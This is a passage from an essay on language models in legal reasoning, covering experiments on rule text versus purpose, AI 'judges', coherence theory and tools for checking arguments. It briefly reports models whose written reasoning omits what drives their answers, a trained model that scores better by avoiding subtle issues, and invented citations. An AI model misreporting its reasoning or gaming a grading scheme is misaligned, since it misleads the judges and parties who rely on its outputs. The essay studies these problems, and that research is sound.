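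In the first experiment, which ended in January 2025, 115 people and four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90b) rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. Some participants saw cases from an earlier publication. Others saw matching new cases that Nunes and colleagues wrote, which could not have been in the models' training data.

Text and purpose both affected the ratings of the people and of every language model. Breaking a rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old cases and 2.78 in the new ones. The effect was also smaller in the new cases for the language models, falling from between 3.08 and 4.2 points to between 2.62 and 3.54. The researchers had expected no difference between old and new cases. The new cases were not yet online, so memorised answers can hardly explain why the models and people reacted to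 them in the same way.

The second experiment used four newer, smaller systems (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), several wordings of the instructions and a reversed rating scale. The systems' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's, and the lowest correlation was 0.775.

Two further experiments come close to the check for unexplained changes. In earlier research, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the text than people who had to answer within four. Nunes and colleagues gave language models the same instructions about time. The systems returned a single number either way, so the instruction did not change how long they could think, and it gave them no reason to weigh purpose differently. Two of the four older systems, GPT-4o and Llama, showed no detectable change. The other two did, as these shares of "broke the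 rule" answers show:

| Case and instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text broken, "4 seconds" | 54% | 89% |
| Only the text broken, "15 seconds" | 70% | 98% |
| Only the purpose broken, "4 seconds" | 46% | 18% |
| Only the purpose broken, "15 seconds" | 49% | 24% |

The differences between the columns are larger than the effect of the instruction. Claude 3 Opus usually followed the text when it conflicted with the purpose, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was split much more evenly between the two. The instruction also affected all four smaller systems. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to wait. These effects varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

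The last experiment varied the reasoning effort of five systems available by early July 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b. Nunes and colleagues collected 60 sets of answers from each at low, medium and high effort. Three systems showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text a little less weight at higher effort (the measured effect fell from 0.79 to 0.69), and gpt-oss-120b found the most violations at low effort. In a small sample of the systems' written reasoning, few passages mentioned the rule's purpose, even in cases that violated only the purpose. A tester who relied on the written reasoning alone might therefore underestimate how much purpose affects the answers.

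All this is good evidence that language models respond to a rule's purpose when they apply it. However, the researchers stated each purpose outright, and nobody disputed it. In Tom's case, the parties disagree about which purposes the rule serves and how much each matters. The researchers also compared the models' answers with the opinions of ordinary people, who were not deciding what the law requires.

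### The language model as appeal judge

Posner and Saran's experiments seem at first to show the opposite. In their war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o, a 2024 system, followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, unlike the federal judges. They tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

GPT-4o could be "formalist" in disregarding sympathy for a defendant and still weigh the purposes of rules, as it weighed them for Nunes and colleagues. The purpose of the dog rule supports one reading of it, whereas sympathy for a defendant is not a value behind the law on appeals. The appeal experiment never set a purpose of the law against its wording, so it cannot show how GPT-4o would decide such a conflict.

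A follow-up experiment concerned choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute. Participants acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a claim about a car accident. Depending on the version, they had to apply a firm rule or a flexible standard. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, describes the human judges' decisions as inconsistent and occasionally mistaken about the facts or the law. GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) gave the legally correct answer every time.

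The correct answer is usually clear under a firm rule, but under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard deliberately leaves to her. The experiment counts such a departure as an error, so a perfect score could come from a system that weighs the relevant interests well or from one that hardly weighs them at all.

Posner is wary of the perfect score. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that language models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out much of what influenced the judges. If he is right, a language model's answers will rank values more as published opinions do than as judges privately do. That could be an advantage, because the published ranking is the one lawyers can cite and the parties can contest.

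### Objections to weighing

In 1988 US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Safety and family enjoyment have no common unit, so on this view saying that one outweighs the other has no clear meaning.

The guardian still has to open the gate or keep it shut, and either choice puts one interest above the other. Bench-Capon's framework requires only a preference between the values, without any unit. Alexy's formula requires much more, because multiplication assumes that a serious interference counts exactly four times as much as a light one. If the top of the scale were 3 instead of 4, safety would score 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 against 4 in the second row of the park table, and the tie would become a win for Tom. Nothing about the park would have changed, and nobody has given a reason for preferring one scale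 to the other. The objection therefore succeeds against the formula as a calculation, but not against ranking the values.

A related worry is that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. If Tom's parents received a notice with the figure 2.0 on it, they might assume that somebody had measured something. But the figure is based on six estimates, and the parents can challenge any of them. They could ask, for example, why the danger is rated moderate when the accident book lists only bruises. A judgment that just declares safety "more important in the circumstances" gives them less to challenge.

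The formula is most useful as a list of questions: how badly each value would be harmed, how much it matters in general, and how good the evidence is. An output can address all of them in words. If it uses numbers, a tester should vary them within reasonable limits. If the result changes, as it does for Tom, the output should describe the case as close.

It also matters who may choose the ranking. Bench-Capon follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that a judge should be guided by the values that the legislature seeks to protect. A language model's own ranking has no such authority, and the ranking a court gets may depend on which product it buys. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked language models for advice in cases where breaking a contract and paying damages would be more efficient than performing it. On identical facts, one model recommended breach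 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling the models to act as an attorney shifted the advice in opposite directions in different model families. Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a language model means choosing between philosophies of contract law. Similarly, a town that automated its park fines with a language model would get a ranking of values that its council had never voted on.

This is a reason to run the test before anyone relies on the outputs. If the council has ranked pedestrian safety first, for example in the preamble to the by-laws, a tester can check whether the outputs follow that ranking. An output can also cite the preamble or a precedent as the source of its ranking, so that the parties can look it up.

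Sometimes neither the legislature nor a court has ranked the values. Posner wants a human to make close calls, so that other people can argue about the choice. Advice to Tom's parents can give the result under each ranking, but a draft judgment should mark the sentence that adopts one, because the judge who signs the draft adopts that ranking too, even if she doesn't notice it.

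## Coherence of an interpretation with the rest of the law

A draft judgment that keeps Tom out for the sake of safety may rank values in a way that doesn't fit the rest of the law. For example, the same town may let horses use the footpaths, or its courts may have put family enjoyment first in a dispute about a playground. Neither would contradict a ban on children's bicycles, but both would count against the draft's interpretation because the related rules and decisions don't support it.

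### What coherence requires beyond consistency

Legal theorists agree that coherence is more than logical consistency, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning*, many don't make clear what else it is. Neil MacCormick held that legal rules are coherent if they serve a common value or follow from a common principle. He wanted judges to find principles that justify an existing branch of the law, then decide the new case as those principles suggest. Suppose the park by-laws allow dogs on a lead, ball games away from the flower beds and slow cycling on the paths. A judge could explain all three by the principle that people may enjoy the park as they like if they endanger nobody, and this principle supports letting Tom in.

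Ronald Dworkin set two tests for an interpretation. It must fit enough of the existing statutes and decisions to count as an interpretation of them rather than an invention. If several interpretations fit, the judge should choose the one that gives the law the best moral justification. Dworkin wanted judges to read the law as if a single author, the community, had written all of it. He thought a state can justify forcing people to obey only if common principles govern everyone. In Tom's case, both readings might pass the test of fit, so the judge would have to ask which gives the town's rules the better moral justification.

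The philosopher Amalia Amaya puts coherence at the centre of legal justification. Lamond (2017), in *Legal Reasoning for Hedgehogs*, compares her theory to the hedgehog in an ancient Greek saying, which "knows one big thing". Amaya defends coherence only for judges who reason with virtues such as diligence, open-mindedness and the courage to face criticism, as Huntsman (2025) explains in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*. A judge may have very coherent beliefs about the park precisely because she never asked for the accident book. It is hard to say what diligence would mean for a language model, but a reader can at least check whether an output deals with the evidence against its interpretation.

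### Coherence with what

Theories of justified belief usually ask whether one person's beliefs cohere with each other. Joseph Raz pointed out that this approach doesn't work for law, because the content of the law does not depend on any one person's beliefs. Coherence in law needs a base that everyone shares, and he suggested court decisions together with the acts of legislatures and regulators.

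A tester should therefore measure an output's internal coherence separately from its coherence with the law. An output is internally coherent if its own statements support each other. It coheres with the law if the rules and decisions in force support it, including those it doesn't mention. An output can easily be made internally coherent by leaving out relevant law, such as the by-law that sets a speed limit for bicycles.

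Theorists also disagree about how much of the law an interpretation must cohere with. A national traffic code might define a bicycle as a vehicle, for example, while the park by-laws treat cycling as normal. Barbara Levenbook and Raz both favour local coherence, which here means coherence with the law on parks. Levenbook argues that principles peculiar to one field can legally justify a decision even if it makes the legal system as a whole less coherent. Dworkin wanted coherence across the whole system, but he too gave priority to the case's own field, unless the boundaries between fields no longer match what people consider important. ChatGPT's answer about the park mentioned traffic codes but didn't explain why a definition written for roads should govern a park, as a draft judgment would need to.

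### Coherence as a score

These accounts leave a good deal to the judge's intuition. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, offer an exact definition. It starts with a set of elements, which in law could be readings, facts and rulings. Elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, elements that conflict have a negative one, and each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into accepted and rejected ones:

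- A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both.
- It satisfies a negative constraint if it accepts one element and rejects the other.

The coherence of a division is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

Tom's case needs five elements, with arbitrary weights in brackets:

- H1: "vehicle" includes children's bicycles.
- H2: "vehicle" excludes children's bicycles. H1 and H2 conflict (5).
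- E1: people ordinarily call a bicycle a vehicle. This supports H1 (2).
- E2: the rule exists to keep the park peaceful and safe. This supports H2 (3).
- E3: a court once let a child's scooter into the park. This supports H2 (2).

| Accepted | Rejected | Score | Score with 3 extra points per accepted item of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2, E2, E3 | H1, E1 | 12 | 18 |
| H1, E1 | H2, E2, E3 | 12 | 15 |
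| H2, E1, E2, E3 | H1 | 10 | 19 |
| H1, E1, E2, E3 | H2 | 7 | 16 |

Without the extra points, the division in the top row satisfies every constraint and scores 12. But it also rejects E1, because once H1 is rejected, the link between them counts only if E1 is rejected too. The judge would then have to deny a fact about English because she had read a by-law narrowly.

The mirror image in the second row, which keeps Tom out, also scores 12. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in *Chapter 6* of their textbook on modelling the mind. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements keeps every pair that was on the same side together, so the score cannot change. Their example is a person who flips all her beliefs, and so now thinks the moon is made of cheese, but is exactly as coherent as before.

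Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this by favouring some elements. In what they call a foundational problem, the favoured elements must be accepted. In a discriminating problem, they get extra weight but can still be rejected if the rest of the network outweighs them. The last column treats Tom's case as a discriminating problem. The best division now admits him and keeps E1, scoring 19 points against 18 for the division that discards E1. E1 is kept because its 3 extra points exceed the 2 points lost by separating it from H1. With only 1 extra point per item, the division that discards E1 would again score higher, by 14 to 13.

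The definition has two weaknesses that matter in law. First, accepting two conflicting readings loses only the points assigned to their conflict. If the conflict between H1 and H2 had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the most coherent division would accept both readings, with 16 points against 15, even though they contradict each other. A legal version would have to forbid accepting contradictory readings, whatever the weights. Second, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, each constraint links only two statements. Take the statements "no vehicles may enter", "a bicycle is a vehicle" and "Tom may enter on his bicycle". Any two of them are compatible, but all three together are not. Inconsistencies of this kind are ordinary in legal argument, and a network of pairwise constraints would not detect them.

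The size of a network can also be a problem. Five elements allow 32 divisions, which a person could check by hand, but 100 elements allow more than 10^30. No known fast method always finds the best division of a large network. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe an approximation that guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the best total, but Blokpoel and van Rooij warn that a division with nearly the best score may look nothing like the best one. If no court had ruled on the scooter, Tom would win by only 14 to 13. In a large network with a margin that narrow, an approximation could easily return the wrong reading.

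### Theories that explain decided cases

Lawyers rarely have the weights that a network needs. A line of work in AI and Law instead compares theories by the decisions they explain. It goes back to Thorne McCarty, whose TAXMAN project of the 1970s tried to reconstruct the arguments of both the majority and the dissenting judges in a US tax case. McCarty later described the work of a lawyer or judge in a hard case as building a theory of the disputed rules that gives the result they want, and convincing others that it is better than the opponent's. Prakken calls such accounts perhaps the most ambitious in the field, but McCarty completed only parts of his system.

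In Bench-Capon and Sartor's *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), a theory that explains legal decisions consists of descriptions of cases, factors that each favour one side and promote one value, rules that lead from factors to an outcome, and rankings of the rules and of the values. The two rankings must match, so anyone who prefers one rule to another also commits to preferring the values behind it. A theory explains a decision if one of its rules yields that outcome and no other applicable rule defeats that rule.

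Their example adds a third dispute to those about Post's fox and Keeble's ducks. In *Young v Hitchens*, a commercial fisherman was closing his net around a shoal when a competitor sped through the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. Each side can build a theory from the two earlier decisions:

| Theory | Winner in *Young* | Ranking | Where the ranking comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession only | defendant | none | not needed, but the theory cannot explain *Keeble* |
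| Livelihood | plaintiff | plaintiff's livelihood above lack of possession | *Keeble* |
| Livelihood and land | defendant | livelihood on one's own land above lack of possession | *Keeble* |
| | | lack of possession above livelihood alone | no decision |
| Two livelihoods | defendant | plaintiff's livelihood above lack of possession | *Keeble* |
| | | lack of possession plus defendant's livelihood above plaintiff's livelihood | no decision |

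The defendant won the actual case, and Bench-Capon and Sartor think the judges probably relied on the theory with two livelihoods. That theory needs a ranking that no precedent supports, but the ranking is plausible because a win for the plaintiff would promote only productive work, while a win for the defendant would promote it and also avoid needless lawsuits. The theory about land also needs an unsupported ranking, and there is no similar reason to accept it.

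Bench-Capon and Sartor list what makes one theory better than another, without defining coherence exactly. A theory should explain more decisions, or more important ones, its rankings should not contradict each other, and few of them should lack support from either a decision or an established value. They also consider simplicity, meaning fewer factors, but hesitate because an opponent can easily attack a theory by raising a factor it leaves out.

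Suppose someone hunts ducks for a living on common land and a neighbour scares them away. Under the theory based on the two parties' livelihoods, the hunter wins. If one adds land ownership as a factor, the theory still explains all three old cases but no longer decides the new one. Bench-Capon and Sartor see no general way to choose between the simpler and the fuller version. One has to check in the judgments whether the judges cared that Keeble owned the pond.

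Later programs automated part of this work. Chorley and Bench-Capon, in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, describe CATE, an editor in which a person assembles a theory and gets code that applies it to cases. Their program AGATHA searched for good theories automatically, but people still had to supply the factors and values.

### Language models that rate coherence

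Language models can supply much of this material from ordinary text. Huntsman has one language model extract the main statements from a debate. Another decides which pairs of statements are related and rates the consistency of each pair from 0 to 10. He usually repeats the rating 25 to 50 times and takes the median. A conventional program then finds the most coherent division of the statements. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (2025) reports a separate test in which language models were asked to rebuild known networks from sentences generated from them. Models optimised for reasoning gave promising results.

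Huntsman considers GPT-4 better than a human expert at rating consistency. His evidence comes from a network that Thagard built by hand about the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner. In the four largest disagreements between GPT-4 and Thagard, Huntsman sides with GPT-4. But in two of them, Thagard had recognised that the statements were consistent and treated them otherwise for technical reasons, so this is weak support for a general claim.

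His legal example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in American schools. The network has 22 statements from the oral argument. The best division groups the case against segregation with three statements by Paul Wilson, the lawyer for Kansas, including his admission that the doctrine of "separate but equal" might not be valid. Huntsman concludes that the method "mirrors the reasoning of the court".

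That is too generous, because another of Wilson's three statements is that segregation harms Black children but that the harm is legally insignificant. Accepting this group of statements means accepting both the harm, which the Court recognized, and its legal insignificance, which the Court rejected. The trouble probably comes from combining two claims in one statement, which a language model did before anyone computed a score. The case is also so famous that the training data of o1-mini, the system that rated the pairs, surely included it. The method may still be useful for finding tensions in a long draft if a person checks each tension it reports.

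### Coherent and invented

Coherence does not protect against invented sources, because a made-up ruling can fit an argument better than any real one. Huntsman prompts the language model to ignore whether statements are true and to give two false but consistent claims the full score of 10.

In the park network, a single invented citation can change the outcome. Suppose the scooter ruling does not exist, and a draft instead cites an invented ruling against children's bicycles, which supports H1 with the same weight of 2. If the invented ruling gets the usual 3 extra points, the guardian wins by 18 to 17. If only evidence that somebody has checked gets extra points, Tom wins by 16 to 15, and the best division rejects the invented ruling. Even in drafts without numbers, a citation should not count as evidence until someone has found the source.

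Magesh and colleagues ran the 2024 test of commercial research tools mentioned earlier. Janeček and Sartor give the share of bad answers in that test as 17% to 34%, which includes false statements about the law as well as invented sources. In the more recent study by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cited only real paragraph numbers, but it had received a list of the relevant precedents. The study therefore does not show how often a current system invents cases when it has to find precedents itself.

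A citation to a real source can still be unsound. In the Turkish photocopies case, GPT-5.4 relied on an overturned ruling, which a program that only checks whether a source exists would have accepted. Somebody has to read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Janeček and Sartor expect automatic citation checks to make errors rarer and checking easier, but they warn that a lawyer may still spend more time verifying an output than the output saved.

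### Coherent and unjust

*Brown* also shows how little coherence can settle when the law is bad. Because of the symmetry property, Huntsman's best division scores the same whichever half one accepts. He accepts the half against segregation because it contains the claim that segregation harms children, for which the Court had outside evidence, including an experiment in which psychologists had shown dolls to Black children. If one instead gives priority to the statement in the other half that earlier Supreme Court cases required upholding the Kansas law, the same network with the same weights would produce a result upholding segregation. Wilson made a similar argument when he told the Court that the old cases, until overruled, were "the best guide we have".

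Theorists disagree about what a judge should do in such a position. Levenbook holds that a judge who prefers a morally better decision to one that matches the trend of the existing law has made a legal mistake, since changing the law is the legislature's job. MacCormick required only a minimum of coherence, beyond which the consequences of a decision could outweigh it. Raz asks instead why coherence should ever lead a judge to depart from the morally best decision that the law permits. He answers that a court can change only the piece of law in front of it, so a reform by judges may leave neighbouring rules that work against each other, whereas a legislature can replace them all at once. This is a reason to value local coherence, but a good enough moral reason can override it.

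Dworkin's test of justification is meant to rule out unjust readings, but it applies only to readings that fit the rest of the law. In a thoroughly unjust system, a just reading may not fit well enough. Janeček and Sartor note a further risk with language models, which may promote outdated or even overruled views that are common in the training texts. Such views cohere with each other because the lawyers who wrote them cited one another for decades.

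Coherence is still worth asking for in a draft judgment. If a draft departs from the surrounding law, the judge should know that it does and which decisions it conflicts with, so that she can decide whether the reason for the departure is good enough.

### Whether a language model can hold a theory of the law

A theory in CATE has fixed rankings that anyone can read and that decide every case. A language model that answers Tom's parents today and a scooter rider tomorrow has nothing comparable to apply, unless someone puts the earlier answer into the prompt. Janeček and Sartor describe its competence as "primarily linguistic and discursive" rather than based on knowledge or rules. It could build a new theory for every question, so that purpose governs Tom's bicycle and ordinary meaning governs the scooter, and each answer might be coherent by itself. This is acceptable for an advocate, since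 McCarty's lawyer also starts from the result the client wants, but not for a body that decides many people's cases.

On the other hand, the same trained network produces all of a model's answers, and human judges also decide one case at a time and seldom write down a theory of the law. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that language models have fairly stable leanings, such as Claude 3 Opus's preference for a rule's text over its purpose. Such leanings fall well short of a theory, though, and may not extend to untested questions.

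It may be impossible to settle whether anything inside a language model deserves to be called a theory. Whether one theory explains its answers is a more manageable question, and Bench-Capon and Sartor's method fits it well. A tester can take answers to park disputes, like those used earlier to infer a value ordering, treat them as decided cases and look for a theory that explains them. Explaining them all is not enough, because anyone can account for a disorderly set of answers by adding a new factor for each exception. The tester should therefore build the theory from half of the answers and use it to predict the other half. If the predictions fail, or if they succeed only with a long list of unsupported rankings, the answers probably do not come from a common view of the law. (If the same question gets different answers on different days, no theory can explain them.)

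A town could also write the theory itself and include it in every prompt. For example, the theory could be that cycling is allowed wherever it endangers nobody, and that safety comes first in doubtful cases. The language model would then only have to follow the theory, and a tester could check each output against it. Tom's parents could also read the theory and raise objections with the council without waiting for a decision about a bicycle.

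## Turning a written answer into an argument that can be checked

Someone has to find the arguments in an output's prose before anyone can label them or check them against a town's theory of its by-laws. Sartor limits his formal account to "saturated" arguments, which state every premise, as everyday arguments rarely do. A police officer who tells Lisa that she owes 100 euros because she drove at 80 km/h leaves out the speed limit and the rule that sets the fine. Nobody would dispute either of those premises, but in a hard case the missing premise is often the disputed one.

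### The park answer, step by step

The first step is to find the claims in the answer, and careful readers can disagree about what they are. ChatGPT's answer about the park, which Janeček and Sartor printed, includes the remark that a child's bike "doesn't magically stop being a 'vehicle'", because small bicycles are bicycles too. One reader will take this as a claim that the rule covers Tom's bicycle. Another will notice that the answer to the question about bicycles in general was "Often yes, but not always", and will find only the claim that children's bicycles are treated the same as other bicycles.

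The next step is to identify the unstated premises. On the first reading, Tom's machine is a vehicle because it is a bicycle, which follows only if every bicycle is a vehicle under this rule. A charitable reader adds that premise, perhaps without noticing, and the argument becomes valid. But the guardian's case rests entirely on that premise, and "not always" contradicts it. The "safe, most defensible" reading also lacks a premise. It would follow if an unclear prohibition covered everything it might cover, but many legal systems resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person accused.

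A reader can make any argument valid this way. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) points out that the reader can simply add a premise saying that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. An example is "If many traffic codes call a bicycle a vehicle, Tom may not ride in this park." The validity of a completed argument therefore doesn't show that the output was well reasoned. A reader can also be too uncharitable and supply a less plausible premise than the text suggests.

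Pastor and Oostdijk limit this freedom by requiring readers to name the argument scheme behind each missing premise. Five annotators applied their guidelines to 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet left a premise or conclusion unstated was 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreeing on what was missing is presumably harder. Pastor and Oostdijk also cite the linguist Anne Reboul, who argues that people believe an unstated message more readily because they had to work it out themselves. If she is right, a judge may find a draft more convincing when it leaves its weakest premise unstated.

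The reader then has to identify the canons. The point that many traffic codes define a bicycle as a vehicle could be an argument from technical meaning or from harmony with related laws. In the first case, the next critical question is whether the park rule uses "vehicle" as a technical term; in the second, it is whether traffic codes and park by-laws are related closely enough.

Marking which arguments attack each other is harder still. In ChatGPT's answer, bicycles are included if the rule protects pedestrians and are probably not included if it prevents noise. A reader who treats these as rival claims about the rule's purpose will let the two arguments attack each other and label both undecided. A stricter reader will object that both conditional statements can be true, and that neither argument reaches a conclusion that could be attacked, because the answer leaves the rule's purpose open.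 The remark that many parks informally tolerate small children on bikes could support either side. It may show that parks do not understand such rules to cover children, or it may count against Tom, because tolerating something implies that the rule forbids it.

Finally, the reader assigns strengths and computes the result. The answer contains words such as "often" and "less likely" but no numbers. One common rule, called DF-QuAD, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and the claim a starting value, here 0.5. It works as follows:

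- Arguments on the same side with strengths *a* and *b* have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
- If the supporting side is stronger by *d*, the claim's value becomes start + (1 − start) × *d*.
- If the attacking side is stronger by *d*, it becomes start − start × *d*.

The claim in the table is that the rule covers Tom's bicycle. Suppose the traffic codes support this claim with strength 0.6 and everyday speech opposes it with the same strength. According to ChatGPT's answer, "vehicle" in everyday speech often means a car, truck or motorbike. Suppose also that the remark about toleration has a strength of 0.5.

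| How the reader sorts the sentences | For | Against | Final value | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration shows that the rule does not cover children | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | rides in |
| Toleration implies a ban | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | stays out |
| Toleration is not an argument about meaning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | tie |
| As in the previous row, but an earlier remark about "rules and ordinances" counts as a separate argument of 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.62 | stays out |

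The readers agree on how strong each argument is. They get different results only because they divide and sort the same sentences differently.

### The cost of doing this by hand

Encoding a statute for an expert system requires the same kind of choices. Janeček and Sartor give the example of a notice that "individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply". An engineer has to write either AND or OR, and so decides whether applicants need both degrees. A purely deductive system also requires someone to rewrite every affected rule whenever a new exception appears, whereas a defeasible system can store the exception separately.

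Sartor calls encoding legal knowledge "a costly process that often leads to idiosyncratic or anyway dubious results". He considers this the main reason formal work on legal argument has had little effect on practice. Rule-based systems have succeeded in fields such as tax and social security, which have many uncontroversial rules. Sartor hopes that language models can extract premises and arguments from legal texts at much lower cost. Researchers have begun to test whether they can in several ways.

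### Letting a language model build the arguments

An argumentative language model lists arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength. A fixed rule such as DF-QuAD then computes the result. Anyone who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument and see how the result changes, but the correction applies only to that case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to carry corrections over to later cases. Its language model reads the general guidelines once and builds a graph of arguments for each possible decision, with a condition attached to each argument. For a new case, the language model extracts only the relevant facts. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and computes the result from those that remain.

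Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on medicine, not law. Each method had to recommend treatments for 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The correct answers came from a set of rules that an oncologist helped to write and also reviewed. The table shows how often each method's recommendations matched those answers when it used two small open-weight language models.

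| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Argumentative language model, four versions | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.3% to 84.9% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

Structure usually made the recommendations less accurate. All eight versions of the argumentative language models scored below the same language model working alone, and so did 14 of the 16 versions of ArgEval. The two that did better are weaker evidence for ArgEval because nobody had picked them in advance. The results probably varied so much because a mistake in a general graph affects every later case. However, all eight versions of the argumentative language models were better than the unaided systems at ranking the treatments from most to least suitable.

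ArgEval's main benefit is that people can correct it. Dejl and colleagues examined a version with a middling score that had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable drug for one elderly patient. The graph for radiotherapy gave too little weight to the objections, so they adjusted the strengths. The graph for surgery already contained the right objections, but the language model had failed to apply them to a tumour in that part of the brain. They fixed this by rewording two definitions. After these changes, the match rate across all patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as gpt-oss-20b alone.

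So greater contestability did not have to mean lower accuracy in the end, at least in a favourable setting. The patients differed in only five characteristics, one of them irrelevant, so a correction for one patient was likely to help many others. Dejl and colleagues also knew the right answer. If Tom's parents persuaded a town to give safety less weight in its graph, the change would also affect the next scooter rider, and the council would have to decide without an answer key whether it was an improvement.

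### Comparing cases without coded factors

The formal models of precedent need a list of factors for every old case. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, leave the old cases in ordinary prose and list factors only for the new one. A language model reads each old case and decides whether the new case's factors cover it. If they do, the old case is relevant, and the model identifies which of those factors the old case contains. A program then works out which cases defeat which. A case defeats a less specific one with a different outcome, and a default outcome applies unless the cases overturn it.

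Suppose a bank refused a credit card to someone with a short credit history. It approved another applicant who had a short credit history, a low income, and years of steady employment. A new applicant has a short credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second case is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither low income nor steady employment. The first case is relevant and undefeated, so the method recommends a refusal.

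Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. They compared it with putting all the cases into a single prompt, with or without an explanation of the rules. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an old system, with refusal as the default:

| Factors in the new case | Single prompt | Single prompt with rules | Structured method | Old cases that are relevant, on average |
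|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76% | 56% | 28% | 6% |
| 8 | 34% | 44% | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct here if it matches the formal method's result with perfect factors, so the scores do not measure whether a bank or court would agree with it. When given the single prompt without rules, the model had to infer what the researchers wanted.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but the last column suggests another explanation. They found that the language models were too ready to call old cases relevant. When the new case has all ten factors, every old case is relevant, so this bias causes no errors. When it has six, only about one old case in sixteen is relevant, and the biased models count precedents that should have no influence. Legal disputes are usually closer to the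 top row than the bottom one, because they involve only some of the possible factors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each trade secrets case had four factors out of a possible 26.

Even for relevant cases, factor extraction was only about 80% accurate. In Horty's formal models, missing one factor can be enough to make a precedent seem binding when a court could have distinguished it. The program would then apply the wrong precedent, even though it followed its rules correctly. But it always uses the same method, whereas the language models with a single prompt sometimes just counted the factors for and against the applicant, even when told to ignore which side a factor favoured.

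### Grading an answer against a tree of issues

A formal structure can also serve as a marking scheme. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees. Each tree starts with what the plaintiff wants from the court and branches into the issues on which this depends, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. In one case, beneficiaries sued an insurer after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depended on whether the person had choked or had an existing medical condition.

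An answer gets 5 points for reaching the court's final order, up to 2 for raising the issues in the tree and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did. If there are four issues below the top and an answer raises three but decides only two correctly, it gets 2 × ¾ + 3 × ½ = 3 points for its reasoning. The best of twelve systems, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 out of 10. All twelve are now old, so how they failed is more informative than the score. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 raised the right issue but wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that choking was the cause. A smaller system, EXAONE 3.5, never listed the three conditions for an accident. Both kinds of mistake made errors more likely on issues higher up the tree.

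Unlike a single overall mark, such a tree shows the losing party which step to challenge. Two groups of lawyers who used it also gave very similar scores, although language models graded more leniently because they treated similar legal concepts as the same. But a good argument that the court overlooked gets no credit. Lee and colleagues also left out judgments in which the judge had discretion over the order.

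They then trained a small language model to score well on the trees. It decided more issues correctly but raised fewer, probably because it learned to avoid the subtle ones. That would be a problem in hard cases, where the parties are usually fighting over a subtle issue.

### What a solver's approval is worth

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, use DeepSeek v3.2 to write an argument's missing steps, the task that gives a charitable reader the most freedom. They give the model a premise and a claim, and tell it whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim. Other programs translate everything into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks whether the claim follows.

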